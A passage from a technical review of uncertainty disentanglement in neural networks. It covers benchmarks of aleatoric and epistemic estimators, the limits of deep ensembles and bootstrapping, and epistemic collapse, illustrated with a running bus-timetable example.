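Steps 1 to 3 need eight ensembles, or 40 networks, because the run on all the data without added noise serves both tests. Each withheld category adds another ensemble. De Jong and colleagues advise about ten repetitions for small datasets, where results vary more between runs. Plotting the estimates in their own units avoids the problems with correlation. All these tests measure averages, so a model that passes them can still divide the uncertainty wrongly for individual inputs.

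| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Less data raises only the epistemic estimate | The split responds correctly to scarce data |
| Less data lowers the aleatoric estimate | Members have memorised their examples, or disagreement is reducing their average entropy |
| Less data raises the aleatoric estimate | Members underfit, and their errors count as noise |
| Added noise raises the aleatoric estimate by the calculated amount | The noise estimate has the right scale for the added part |
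| Added noise raises the epistemic estimate, but less on the full dataset | Noisy records have made the task harder to learn |
| Added noise raises the epistemic estimate equally on both dataset sizes | The estimates are entangled |
| Withheld inputs raise both estimates | The model detects unfamiliar inputs, but the split doesn't identify the cause |
| Withheld inputs leave the epistemic estimate unchanged | Members agree on inputs they know nothing about, so disagreement gives no warning |

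## Benchmarks of many estimators, and what their correlations show

Tests that change one source of uncertainty at a time require retraining networks many times, so they usually cover only a few methods. A benchmark can cover more by training each method on the full dataset and comparing its two estimates image by image. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) did this for nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates for an image were nearly always both high or both low, and the researchers concluded that none of the formulas they tested separates noise from ignorance. Other researchers reply that correct estimates could also be high or low together.

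### Nineteen methods, thirteen tasks

Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions for each image, so the entropy formulas can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. These include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential learning and the shallow ensemble, which needs less compute because several output layers share one network. The other seven give a single uncertainty score, including the baseline, an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, where one method failed because it needed too much memory and was unstable, all networks started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues trained each for 50 passes through the data, tuned every method separately and repeated the best version five times.

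The reference for noise was human disagreement, measured as the entropy of people's votes on each image. The votes came from ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of ImageNet's validation images in which several people judged each photograph, as they did for CIFAR-10H. The entropy is zero for the many images on which everyone agrees, so even a perfect noise estimate could not reach a rank correlation of 1 with it.

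Epistemic uncertainty has no such reference. Mucsányi and colleagues instead mixed clean images with an equal number of images corrupted enough to cut accuracy by 27%. They scored each estimator by how often it gave a corrupted image higher uncertainty than a clean one. The table gives the ImageNet results for these two tasks and three others.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match human disagreement (rank correlation) | Nearly all methods between 0.37 and 0.46; Mahalanobis about zero |
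| Detect corrupted images | Mahalanobis best; Deep Deterministic Uncertainty worst, with 0.675 |
| Give wrong answers more uncertainty than right ones | Most methods within 0.014 of the baseline; evidential methods clearly better |
| Raise accuracy by declining uncertain images | All methods except Mahalanobis above 0.91; few beat the baseline |
| State calibrated probabilities | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation far better than on the previous two tasks |

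The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training categories. It also trains a small detector on clean and corrupted images, and here the corruptions were as severe as those in the test. Its lead vanished at the next severity level. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation also use held-out data, but to correct the probabilities. The evidential methods' advantage came with lower accuracy, and it disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required them to be about as accurate as the other methods.

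A method's ranking on CIFAR-10 was a poor predictor of its ranking on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two was 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen tasks. For instance, methods that predict their own loss were among the best at matching human disagreement on CIFAR-10 but fell below the baseline on ImageNet.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of reducing a spread of predictions to one number on the twelve methods that produce such a spread, and reported the best for each task. The measure that theory assigns to a task was often not the best. The aleatoric estimate almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic estimate, and the epistemic estimate matched human disagreement surprisingly well. The shallow ensemble was the best of the twelve at detecting corruption, but it did no better than the baseline when it used the measures defined by the entropy formulas.

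### Estimates that rise and fall together

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them, or at least 0.88 according to the conference version by Mucsányi and colleagues. Adding corrupted images, which should raise only the epistemic estimate, barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

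Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer examples of ambiguous kinds of images, so networks also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate how much, they correlated each method's epistemic estimate with human disagreement. The highest correlation was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 must come from the formulas, not the images.

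That comparison is weaker than it looks, because two errors could shift the 0.45 in opposite directions. Wrongly picking up noise in the epistemic estimate would raise it, while the coarse human reference would lower it. The best noise estimates reached only about 0.46 against the same reference, so 0.45 is close to the highest score any method achieved. This correlation could mean that ambiguous images really are less familiar, or that the epistemic estimate is partly a second noise estimate.

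Mucsányi and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score, used as the epistemic estimate, and the baseline's entropy, used as the aleatoric estimate. But a score that detects corrupted photographs does not necessarily identify which clean photographs the network has learned poorly. If ambiguous images are also unfamiliar to the network, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties should be correlated.

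### When correct estimates must correlate

Suppose the bus company has few records of snowy mornings, and journeys on those mornings vary widely. Correct estimates of noise and ignorance will both be high when it snows and low on an ordinary morning. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a retitled version of their paper on disentanglement error that they posted in February 2026, turn this observation into a theorem. With U_a and U_e for the true uncertainties, they write the two estimates as

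u_a = αU_a + ε_a and u_e = βU_e + ε_e

where α and β are positive and the ε terms are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true uncertainties, the covariance of the estimates is αβ times the covariance of U_a and U_e. Correct estimates must therefore correlate whenever the true uncertainties do.

The same assumptions also limit how strong the correlation can be. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

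r(u_a, u_e) = r(U_a, U_e) · r(u_a, U_a) · r(u_e, U_e)

so the estimates can never correlate more strongly than the true uncertainties. A value of 0.78 would require a correlation of at least 0.78 between noise and ignorance themselves. If each estimate had a correlation of 0.9 with its own source, the requirement would rise to 0.96, and at 0.88 it would exceed 1, which is impossible. (The benchmark used rank correlations, for which this equation is only a guide.) Methods at the top of the range, near 0.99, would need almost perfect estimates of two almost proportional quantities.

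Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be perfectly correlated even when both are measured correctly. For example, a very simple classifier could estimate the chance p of a late bus at each hour by counting n records. The variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n. If every hour has the same number of records, this variance is exactly proportional to the noise, p(1 − p), so the correct correlation is 1. Mutual information, however, is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p) for small disagreements. Here that equals 1/(2n), which doesn't depend on p. The benchmark's main results use mutual information, so under this simple model a correlation would be legitimate only if the noisier images were also the rarer ones.

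A faulty ensemble can produce the same pattern. Suppose the members' logits differ by the same small amount s on every image, regardless of how much data the network was trained on. The softmax turns this into a variance of about s²[p(1 − p)]² in the predicted probability, and the mutual information is then about s²p(1 − p)/2. The mutual information therefore rises and falls with the noise, even though the spread of the logits contains no information about epistemic uncertainty. In the theorem's terms, ε_a and ε_e are now related, because both estimates come from the same probabilities. The trade-off between the two estimates that is built into the entropy formulas also links ε_a and ε_e.

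The theorem therefore shows that a high correlation doesn't prove the benchmarked estimates fail, but it doesn't show that they are valid. De Jong and colleagues note in their proof that a method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would also produce a high correlation. But in their main text they call a high correlation on datasets like ImageNet "a sign of a well-calibrated model", which doesn't follow.

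### A measurement that could settle it

To tell real co-occurrence from a faulty estimator, a researcher needs a separate reference for each source on the same images. CIFAR-10H, with about 50 votes per image on average, makes this possible. The vote shares give the noise, and the squared gap between those shares and the ensemble's averaged prediction gives the actual error. The researcher can then hold one reference roughly constant while the other varies:

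| Groups of images to compare | Valid estimates | Entangled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal human disagreement, larger actual error | Only the epistemic estimate rises | Both rise |
| Equal actual error, more human disagreement | Only the aleatoric estimate rises | Both rise |

The correlation between the two references would also show how much correlation to expect from valid estimates. The comparison has to use groups of images, because a network can be right about a single image by luck. It assumes that the voters would have disagreed in the same way as the people who labelled the training data.

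Controlled interventions are another way to test the split, because the experimenter decides which source of uncertainty changes. De Jong and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on ImageNet with three networks trained from scratch. As label noise increased, mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with the error rate, so the epistemic estimate appeared unaffected by the noise. With only four noise levels, however, an estimate that rose and then fell could give the same result. The aleatoric estimate did clearly worse. When they cut the amount of training data, its absolute correlation with the error rate was 0.947, although the label noise had not changed. On this evidence, the aleatoric estimate is faulty on ImageNet, which the correlation between the two estimates could not have established.

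### Medical scans with several annotators

Another approach is to test whether each estimate outperforms the other on the task it is meant for. The *ValUES* framework (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) does this for image segmentation. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods in *ValUES* accurately separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on simulated toy data. On real images, the measure that theory recommends often did not work best, and the results depended heavily on the dataset and the model.

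Christensen and colleagues see two weaknesses in that study. It tested models of noise and models of ignorance only separately. It also simulated noise in street scenes by randomly flipping labels, which they consider too artificial because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce it perfectly.

Their own study, from March 2026, combined four ways of modelling noise with five ways of handling ignorance. The noise models were an ordinary softmax network, a network that predicts Gaussian noise on its logits, and two generative models that draw many possible outlines for each scan. To handle ignorance, they used a five-member ensemble, dropout, two methods that sample weights around a single training run, or nothing. The softmax network with nothing added gives no spread of predictions, so excluding it left 19 combinations.

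They trained each combination five times on three collections: 15,096 lung scan slices and 2,260 slices from scans of throat tumours, each outlined by four experts, and 1,345 photographs of the eye outlined by five. Theory assigns one measure to each of three tasks. The epistemic estimate should be best at detecting altered scans or images from unfamiliar cameras, the aleatoric estimate at matching the experts' disagreement, and total uncertainty at calibration. Christensen and colleagues score each combination by

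Δ = [arctan(U_c/U_i) − π/4] / (π/4)

where U_c is the performance of the measure that theory recommends and U_i that of the alternative. (For calibration error, where lower is better, the sign changes.) Zero means that the two perform equally well, and positive values favour the theory.

If the epistemic estimate detects unfamiliar scans with a score of 0.8 and the aleatoric one with 0.7, Δ is 0.08. Even if the first detected them perfectly and the second did no better than chance, Δ would be only 0.41, so it can't reach its nominal maximum of 1 on this task. Christensen and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute values and point out that Δ doesn't measure statistical dependence. That is also an advantage, because two estimates can correlate for legitimate reasons and still differ in usefulness.

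In most cases the recommended measure was the best, a more favourable result than they report for *ValUES*. Ensembles gave the best results overall, and the plain softmax ensemble had the best average rank by Δ on all three collections. By performance, its average rank out of 19 was 4.8 on lungs, 1.6 on throat tumours and 2.5 on eyes. On lungs, only the ensemble of diffusion models, one of the generative types, ranked better, with 3.7.

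There were still signs of entanglement. Without an ensemble, the score for detecting unfamiliar scans varied noticeably with the noise model, especially for lungs, although only the ignorance model should matter. The epistemic estimate was also less than a fifth of the aleatoric one in every combination that modelled ignorance, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty, and the two scored almost the same on the calibration task. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric one did not help.

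The lung results also depended on how each scan's pixel uncertainties were combined into one score. The simplest score is the average, but uncertain pixels cluster along outlines, so large nodules would look unfamiliar just because of their size. Dividing by the length of the outline gave the best detection.

### Pretrained networks

Christensen and colleagues trained every network from scratch, while the ImageNet benchmark started from pretrained weights. De Jong and colleagues suspect that this matters. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned three copies on CIFAR-10, and compared the resulting ensemble with their earlier ensemble trained from scratch. All the correlations below are between one estimate and the error rate, as either the label noise or the amount of training data changes:

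| Estimate and intervention | Ideal | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, more label noise | 1 | 0.975 | 0.927 |
| Epistemic, less data | 1 | 0.734 | 0.958 |
| Epistemic, more label noise | 0 | 0.985 | 0.312 |
| Aleatoric, less data | 0 | 0.904 | −0.902 |

The most striking contrast, 0.985 against 0.312, is for the epistemic estimate under label noise. These figures are not correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so they aren't comparable to the benchmark's 0.78. The paper's text describes 0.985 as a result for the aleatoric estimate under changing data, but its table and the matching 0.312 in its detailed results support the reading given here. In the last row, the from-scratch ensemble fails almost as badly as the pretrained one, but in the opposite direction.

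The two ensembles differed in size and architecture as well as pretraining. The one trained from scratch had ten members with three convolutional layers each, and the pretrained one had three much deeper members. Toure and Stephens cite the comparison as if the architecture were the same. The fine-tuned members also shared their starting weights, which removes the main source of variety in a deep ensemble, and their epistemic estimates were very small. An ensemble of three separately pretrained ResNet-18s would show whether the shared starting weights caused the small estimates.

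Toure and Stephens ran their own test on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian neural networks, which sample their weights from a learned distribution. They replaced between 10 and 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage rise in mutual information by the percentage rise in the aleatoric estimate. When they trained the whole network, the absolute value of this ratio was at most 0.04, close to the zero suggested by the counting example. With a frozen pretrained network and a Bayesian output layer, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. Here too the two networks had different architectures, so the test does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but its result is consistent with the earlier comparison.

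Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the benchmark reflect pretraining as much as the formulas. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results count against this. De Jong and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, yet for eleven of the twelve methods their estimates were at least as strongly correlated as many from the pretrained ImageNet networks.

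## Model error counted as noise, and ignorance left uncounted

In regression, a few lines of algebra show how each of the two estimates is wrong and why, which a correlation between them can't show. The variance output counts a network's systematic errors as noise, and the disagreement between ensemble members leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having only one training set.

### How systematic error enters the noise estimate

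The variance output v tends to the average squared error. If a recorded outcome is y = μ + ε, where ε is the noise, its squared error is

(y − m)² = ε² + 2ε(μ − m) + (μ − m)²

The first term averages σ² and the middle term averages zero, so v tends to

v = σ² + (μ − m)²

Suppose evening journeys average 35 minutes with a noise variance of 4, but the network predicts 30 minutes. Its variance output then tends to 29, the noise variance plus the squared error of 25. If all five ensemble members predict between 29.9 and 30.1 minutes, the variance between their predictions is at most 0.01. The company would conclude that nearly all the uncertainty is noise, although predicting 35 minutes would cut the variance by 86%. The total of 29 correctly measures the average squared error, and only its split between noise and model error is wrong.

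Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the same result, using y for the outcome without its noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, build on it to argue that current methods cannot fully measure epistemic uncertainty. The equation in their main text uses y for the observed outcome but still adds σ² to the average of (y − m)². This counts the noise twice and would give 33 for the evening journeys. Their appendix has the correct equation.

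Zhang and colleagues tested how well a fitted variance recovers a known amount of noise. They took a network that estimates depth in indoor photographs, added noise to the depth labels, and fitted the variance to the network's errors:

| Variance of the added noise | Fitted variance | Excess | Fitted variance after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.094 | 0.281 |
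| 1.00 | 1.093 | 0.093 | 1.056 |

The excess hardly changes as the noise grows a hundredfold, which is what the formula predicts if the excess is the network's own squared error. (Noise already present in the original labels could account for some of it.)

The last column shows the fix that Zhang and colleagues propose. Each training record gets its own noise value, and training adjusts these values to bring the outcomes, minus their noise, as close as possible to the predictions. After every update, the software standardizes the values to mean zero and variance one. A separate learned quantity sets the size of the noise.

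For noise with constant variance σ², Zhang and colleagues show that the repaired estimate approaches σ² plus the variance of the network's errors across inputs. The repair therefore removes only the square of the average error. It would correct a network that predicts five minutes too few at every hour, but not one that predicts five too few in the evening and five too many in the morning.

On an artificial curve with a noise variance of 0.5, the repair lowered a five-member ensemble's estimate of that variance from 2.53 to 1.77, still more than three times the true value. The members had been trained on squared error, which already pushes the average error towards zero, so the theory probably doesn't explain most of the reduction.

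### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources. The last column of the table shows where each one mainly appears in a deep ensemble's output.

| Source | Meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Gap between the truth and the best model of the chosen type | Predicted noise |
| Estimation bias | Gap between that best model and the average trained model | Predicted noise |
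| Data uncertainty | Change in the trained model if the company had collected a different set of records | Mostly nowhere |
| Procedural uncertainty | Change in the trained model with new starting weights or a new order of examples | Disagreement |
| Distributional uncertainty | Difference between the training data and the cases the model meets in use | Disagreement, if the members happen to diverge |

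Bias, the systematic gap between the average trained model and the truth, consists of approximation error and estimation bias. Jiménez and colleagues accept Hüllermeier and Waegeman's argument that approximation error vanishes for sufficiently flexible networks. They think estimation bias deserves more attention, because it arises whenever developers have limited data and use regularisation.

Regularisation also affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A penalty on large weights, for example, keeps ensemble members from fitting the training data closely and makes them more alike. Strengthening the penalty can therefore increase bias while reducing disagreement between members, so the ensemble may look more certain as its predictions get worse.

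Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial regression problem:

y = sin(1 / [5(x + 0.16)³]) + ε

The noise variance is x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven cycles with almost no noise, but only about 18% of the training inputs fall there. Further right, the curve is smooth, but the noise variance rises to 1. A correct split would attribute the uncertainty mostly to ignorance on the left and mostly to noise on the right.

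The deep ensemble gave the opposite result on the left. Its members missed the oscillations, their predicted noise was far above the true noise, and their disagreement was low. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, the noise estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. Disagreement fell even though the fitted curve on the left was still wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues suggest that misfit looks like noise because the points lie roughly evenly above and below the fitted curve. Slow optimisation can produce the same pattern, as it did when Seitzer and colleagues' network only partly fitted a sine curve. Nix and Weigend showed in 1994, using laser data, that a variance output responds to misfit.

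With 100 training points, the ensemble's disagreement averaged 0.007, while its predictions deviated from the true mean by 0.147 on average. Jiménez and colleagues compare these figures directly, which exaggerates the contrast because the first is a variance and the second is an unsquared deviation. Squaring the deviation gives about 0.022, still three times the disagreement.

### The luck of the sample

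The seed and resampling parts that Jain and Bates measured in classifiers have a counterpart in regression:

variance of m = average over datasets of the variance over seeds + variance over datasets of the average over seeds

A deep ensemble's disagreement estimates only the first term, and adding members never brings in the second.

The constant fitted to the three 4 a.m. journeys is an extreme case, because the ensemble members do not disagree at all. With a true noise variance of 2.25, the true uncertainty about the mean is 0.75, so the squared error on a new journey averages 3.0. On the three training records, the squared error averages only 1.5 over repeated samples, because the fitted mean moves towards whichever records the company has. An ensemble typically reports 1.5 of noise and no ignorance, when the correct figures are 2.25 and 0.75. Error from bias is at least included in the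 total, though it is counted as noise, but the error from having only these three records is missing from both estimates.

Jiménez and colleagues measure what an ensemble leaves out by using a reference distribution, the spread of predictions over many fresh datasets and seeds. They could generate unlimited data for the artificial problem, so they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. They then compared the variance across these 200 networks with the epistemic estimates of two ensembles. One was a bootstrap ensemble, whose members each trained on a random sample 60% the size of the dataset.

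| Estimate | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The deep ensemble's variance was between a sixth and a third of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ensemble's omission of data uncertainty, but they also found that seeds contributed more variance than datasets at almost every input. If so, leaving out variation between datasets should remove less than half of the variance. Some other difference, perhaps in how long the networks trained, must have contributed.

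Their test on New York taxi trips gave a more moderate result. They split 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets, to stand in for fresh datasets, and trained five networks on each to predict the log of trip duration. The reference variance was about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the reference. This agrees well with Jain and Bates's results, in which classifier ensembles captured between half and four-fifths of a bootstrap estimate.

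The taxi data provide much weaker evidence that bias inflates the noise estimate. The ensemble's average predicted variance was 0.122, only 0.0004 away from the average for networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. The difference was larger where the predictions were more biased. But the comparison can't detect errors that remain with more data, because the networks trained on all the trips would also include those errors in their predicted variance.

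### How far bootstrapping helps

On both the taxi trips and the artificial curve, the bootstrap ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was no higher than the deep ensemble's, even though bootstrapping varies the training data and so ought to recover some of the missing variance. Jiménez and colleagues note that resampling cannot produce records unlike those already in the dataset, and that its guarantees hold only for large samples.

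Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, get better results by simulating new outcomes instead of resampling old records. They assume that each member's error is the sum of a part shared by all members, caused by the dataset, and a part of its own, caused by its seed. For M members,

variance of the averaged prediction = dataset part + (seed part) / M

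Their method estimates the two parts separately:

1. Train a deep ensemble as usual, but save a copy of each member after 70% of its training.
2. For every training input, draw a new outcome from the distribution that the fully trained member predicts.
3. Starting from the saved copy, repeat the last 30% of training on these new outcomes.
4. Use the average squared change in the members' predictions as the dataset part, and their original disagreement as the seed part.

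Starting from a partly trained copy keeps the member near its original solution, so the change mostly reflects the new outcomes rather than a new seed. Training takes 30% longer, and each forecast needs twice as many network evaluations. The averaged prediction is the same as before.

Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to eight standard datasets and used the forests' predictions as the true mean. For each dataset they simulated 100 new versions and counted how often an 80% confidence interval contained the true mean at each test input. Their method came closer to 80% than ordinary ensembles on seven of the eight datasets. On concrete strength, its coverage typically missed the target by 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for ordinary ensembles and 57 for an ensemble trained on resampled records. Resampling also often increased the prediction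 error by about 20%.

On a large protein dataset, the dataset part exceeded the seed part when there were fewer than about 5,000 training points. With more data, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N that the usual theory predicts. But Jain and Bates found that the seed part dominated on all four of their tasks, including one on skin lesions with only 900 training images. The number of records therefore doesn't determine by itself how much uncertainty an ensemble misses. The two studies also differed in network type, task and how they created new datasets.

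Neither form of bootstrapping removes bias. The simulated outcomes come from the member's own fitted curve, so retraining on them can't reveal that the curve is wrong. Sluijterman and colleagues found a large bias at some test inputs, and their intervals often missed the true mean there. The theory behind Jain and Bates's estimate also excludes bias, because it assumes the model can represent the true distribution.

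### A bias that averaging leaves in place

Particle physics offers a test on a large dataset with no noise. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* trains networks on 777,102 simulated collisions to replace a slow calculation of squared amplitudes, numbers that determine how likely a collision is to produce a given set of particles. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same input. The ensembles are "repulsive", meaning an extra term in the loss pushes the members' predictions apart.

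A small network with one hidden layer of 32 units overestimated the amplitudes overall. The sum of its relative overestimates was nearly three times the sum of its relative underestimates. Averaging the ensemble members left these totals unchanged, and training ten times longer didn't remove the imbalance. With three layers of 128 units, the two totals almost cancelled, and each was at least 40 times smaller than in the small network. The larger network also reduced the average bias for the largest amplitudes by up to a factor of 100, but some bias remained there, where training examples were scarce.

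Even with the larger networks, averaging could not remove all the error. As the number of members M grew, the ensemble's error fell in proportion to 1/√M, then levelled off at a relative error of about 0.00005. The researchers interpret this floor as the remaining bias.

The reported total can also count the same error twice. Suppose each member's error consists of a shared bias b and an individual part with variance s². Applying the formula for v to every member gives an average predicted variance of σ² + b² + s². The disagreement then adds s² again, although averaging M members reduces the actual contribution of their individual errors to s²/M. In practice, the physicists expect the variance outputs to absorb only a fraction of s², but they found the averaged variances too large on noise-free data.

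They therefore trained another network to predict the error of the ensemble's average, which greatly improved calibration. But when the ensemble had more than about 100 members, the ratio of the error to its predicted standard deviation began to cluster around +1 and −1, because the additional network had learned the size of the remaining error at each input. Since the data contained no noise, the supposedly aleatoric estimate consisted almost entirely of bias.

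### When it helps to count misfit

For some decisions, a variance output that includes misfit is more useful than a pure noise estimate. An older example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In Dyna, an approach from 1991, the program also learns from experience simulated by a learned model of its surroundings. A poor model can make the program learn the wrong things, so the program needs an estimate of which simulations are reliable.

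*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) first compared uncertainty estimates on a noise-free curve, x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with 5,000 training points. Smaller networks could not fit the curve. Within the training range, their variance outputs were large where their predictions were wrong, but the disagreement between ensemble members was not. A large network fitted the curve, and disagreement then rose outside the training range, as it should.

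They then used Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar, whose motion contains no randomness. The program looked several steps ahead with its learned model and gave each simulation of h steps a weight proportional to

exp(−accumulated predicted variance / τ)

where τ controls how strongly uncertainty reduces the weight. Without this weighting, models with only 4 or 16 hidden units severely damaged learning. With it, the program eventually performed as well as one that used no model, and it learned faster.

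Replacing the variance output with ensemble disagreement worked about as well early in training, but performance later collapsed. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the members had converged on similar wrong predictions. Throughout training, in an ensemble of 20 networks with variance outputs, the sum of the average predicted variance and the disagreement correlated more strongly with the actual squared error than either part did alone. The program only needed an estimate of how wrong a prediction might be, so removing misfit from the variance output would have discarded information it used.

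### Reading disagreement as a lower bound

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues with a test that disagreement can pass despite these problems. The test, which applies to classifiers with two categories, groups inputs for which the members' predictions have the same distribution, such as half at 40% and half at 60%. The model is "epistemically calibrated" if the event's frequency in every such group equals the average prediction, which is 50% in this example. The variance of the predictions, here 0.01, then equals their average squared distance from the group's true rate.

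Hoarau proves that the spread in such a model adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction, and so cannot encode bias. Hoarau sees this as complementing the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, and concludes that such models can be trusted "locally". But the guarantee applies to averages over groups. An ensemble whose members all predict 50% for the clear X-rays in the cast example passes the test with zero disagreement, although none of that uncertainty is noise.

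For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend combining several uncertainty methods and checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The bus company could average its errors on 100 held-out evening journeys. With a noise variance of 4, chance alone would rarely move that average more than 0.4 minutes from zero, so an average error of five minutes would have to come from bias. This check works only if the company groups journeys with similar errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

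They also advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or a better model could remove. This rule of thumb does not always hold. On the taxi data, the deep ensemble's estimate exceeded the reference variance for a minority of trips, and a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate was about nine times the reference on average. Disagreement also describes the seed error of a single member, which averaging the members reduces. Still, a developer who follows the advice will not take low disagreement as evidence that a prediction is accurate. The five evening forecasts all fall between 29.9 and 30.1 minutes, yet each is about five minutes too low.

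## Ensembles that agree where they should not

The bus company can find the five-minute error in its evening forecasts by checking them against new evening journeys. It has no journeys yet for its new 2 a.m. service, so its only warning there is disagreement between the ensemble members. But members can agree on inputs that are absent from their training data, and larger networks tend to agree more.

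### Beyond the last record

Suppose the company numbers the hours of its service day from 4 to 24, so that 2 a.m. is hour 26. There are no records at hour 26, so the predicted variance there depends on how the network extrapolates the curve it fitted up to midnight.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The raw output of such a network is made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. If that output is the log variance, the variance grows or shrinks exponentially there. A predicted variance that fell from 16 at 10 p.m. to 8 at 11 p.m. and 4 at midnight would reach 1 at 2 a.m., however much night journeys actually vary. The softplus function prevents exponential growth, but it still lets the variance shrink exponentially towards zero.

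The predicted means continue in the same way. All members have fitted the same records, so their curves have similar slopes at midnight, and members with the same architecture may then follow nearly the same line. Here are three possible outcomes at 2 a.m.:

| Members' means | Members' variances | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | All 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 20 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 96 | 20 | 0 |
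| 14, 17, 19, 23, 27 | All 1 | 1 | 20.8 |

In the first row, the ensemble gives no warning. In the second, one member's log variance curves upwards after midnight, and the variance formula counts the resulting disagreement as noise. The ensemble gives the right kind of warning only in the third row, and even there no data supports the noise estimate.

Far from the training data, a ReLU classifier's logits usually change linearly at different rates, so the gap between them keeps growing and the softmax approaches certainty. If all the ensemble members favour the same class, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both approach zero.

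*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports such agreement in networks that combine information from neighbouring points, such as sensors along a road. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Averaging them improved the NLL by less than 3%, even when the inputs shifted and errors grew. On traffic data, a Gaussian process with much higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty achieved a better NLL, so the ensemble's low estimate did not simply mean that little remained to learn.

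Young derives the disagreement exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise. The members start from random weights with standard deviation α. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, so in all other directions each member keeps its starting weights. The variance of the predictions at an input x is therefore

α² · (length of the part of x that the training inputs do not cover)²

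A Bayesian whose prior gives the weights a standard deviation of τ gets the same expression with τ in place of α. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and the data do not correct α. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty. This is true of the size of the disagreement, but both formulas contain the uncovered part of x, so in this model the ensemble would still rank inputs correctly.

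In another of Young's examples, good training removes the disagreement. Networks learn from many simulated problems. The event they must predict has a 10% chance in half of the problems and a 90% chance in the other half, and the records in each problem don't show which applies. The best single forecast is 50%, so every member learns to predict that. With eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.693 was correct, but it classified nearly all of this as noise.

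### The hole in the heatmap

Epistemic collapse occurs when ensemble members disagree less as networks grow, even though data is still scarce. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, studied it by varying both network size and training set size. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

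Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, and also tested Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the heatmap of mutual information had a diagonal ridge of high values running from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. Large networks with little data, where they expected the peak, fell in a "hole" of low values beside the ridge.

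Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether the CIFAR-10 networks' epistemic uncertainty could be used to pick out unfamiliar images, in this case house numbers. In the hole, the score fell below 0.5, so familiar photographs tended to get higher epistemic uncertainty than the house numbers. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because for a given training set the larger networks were generally more accurate.

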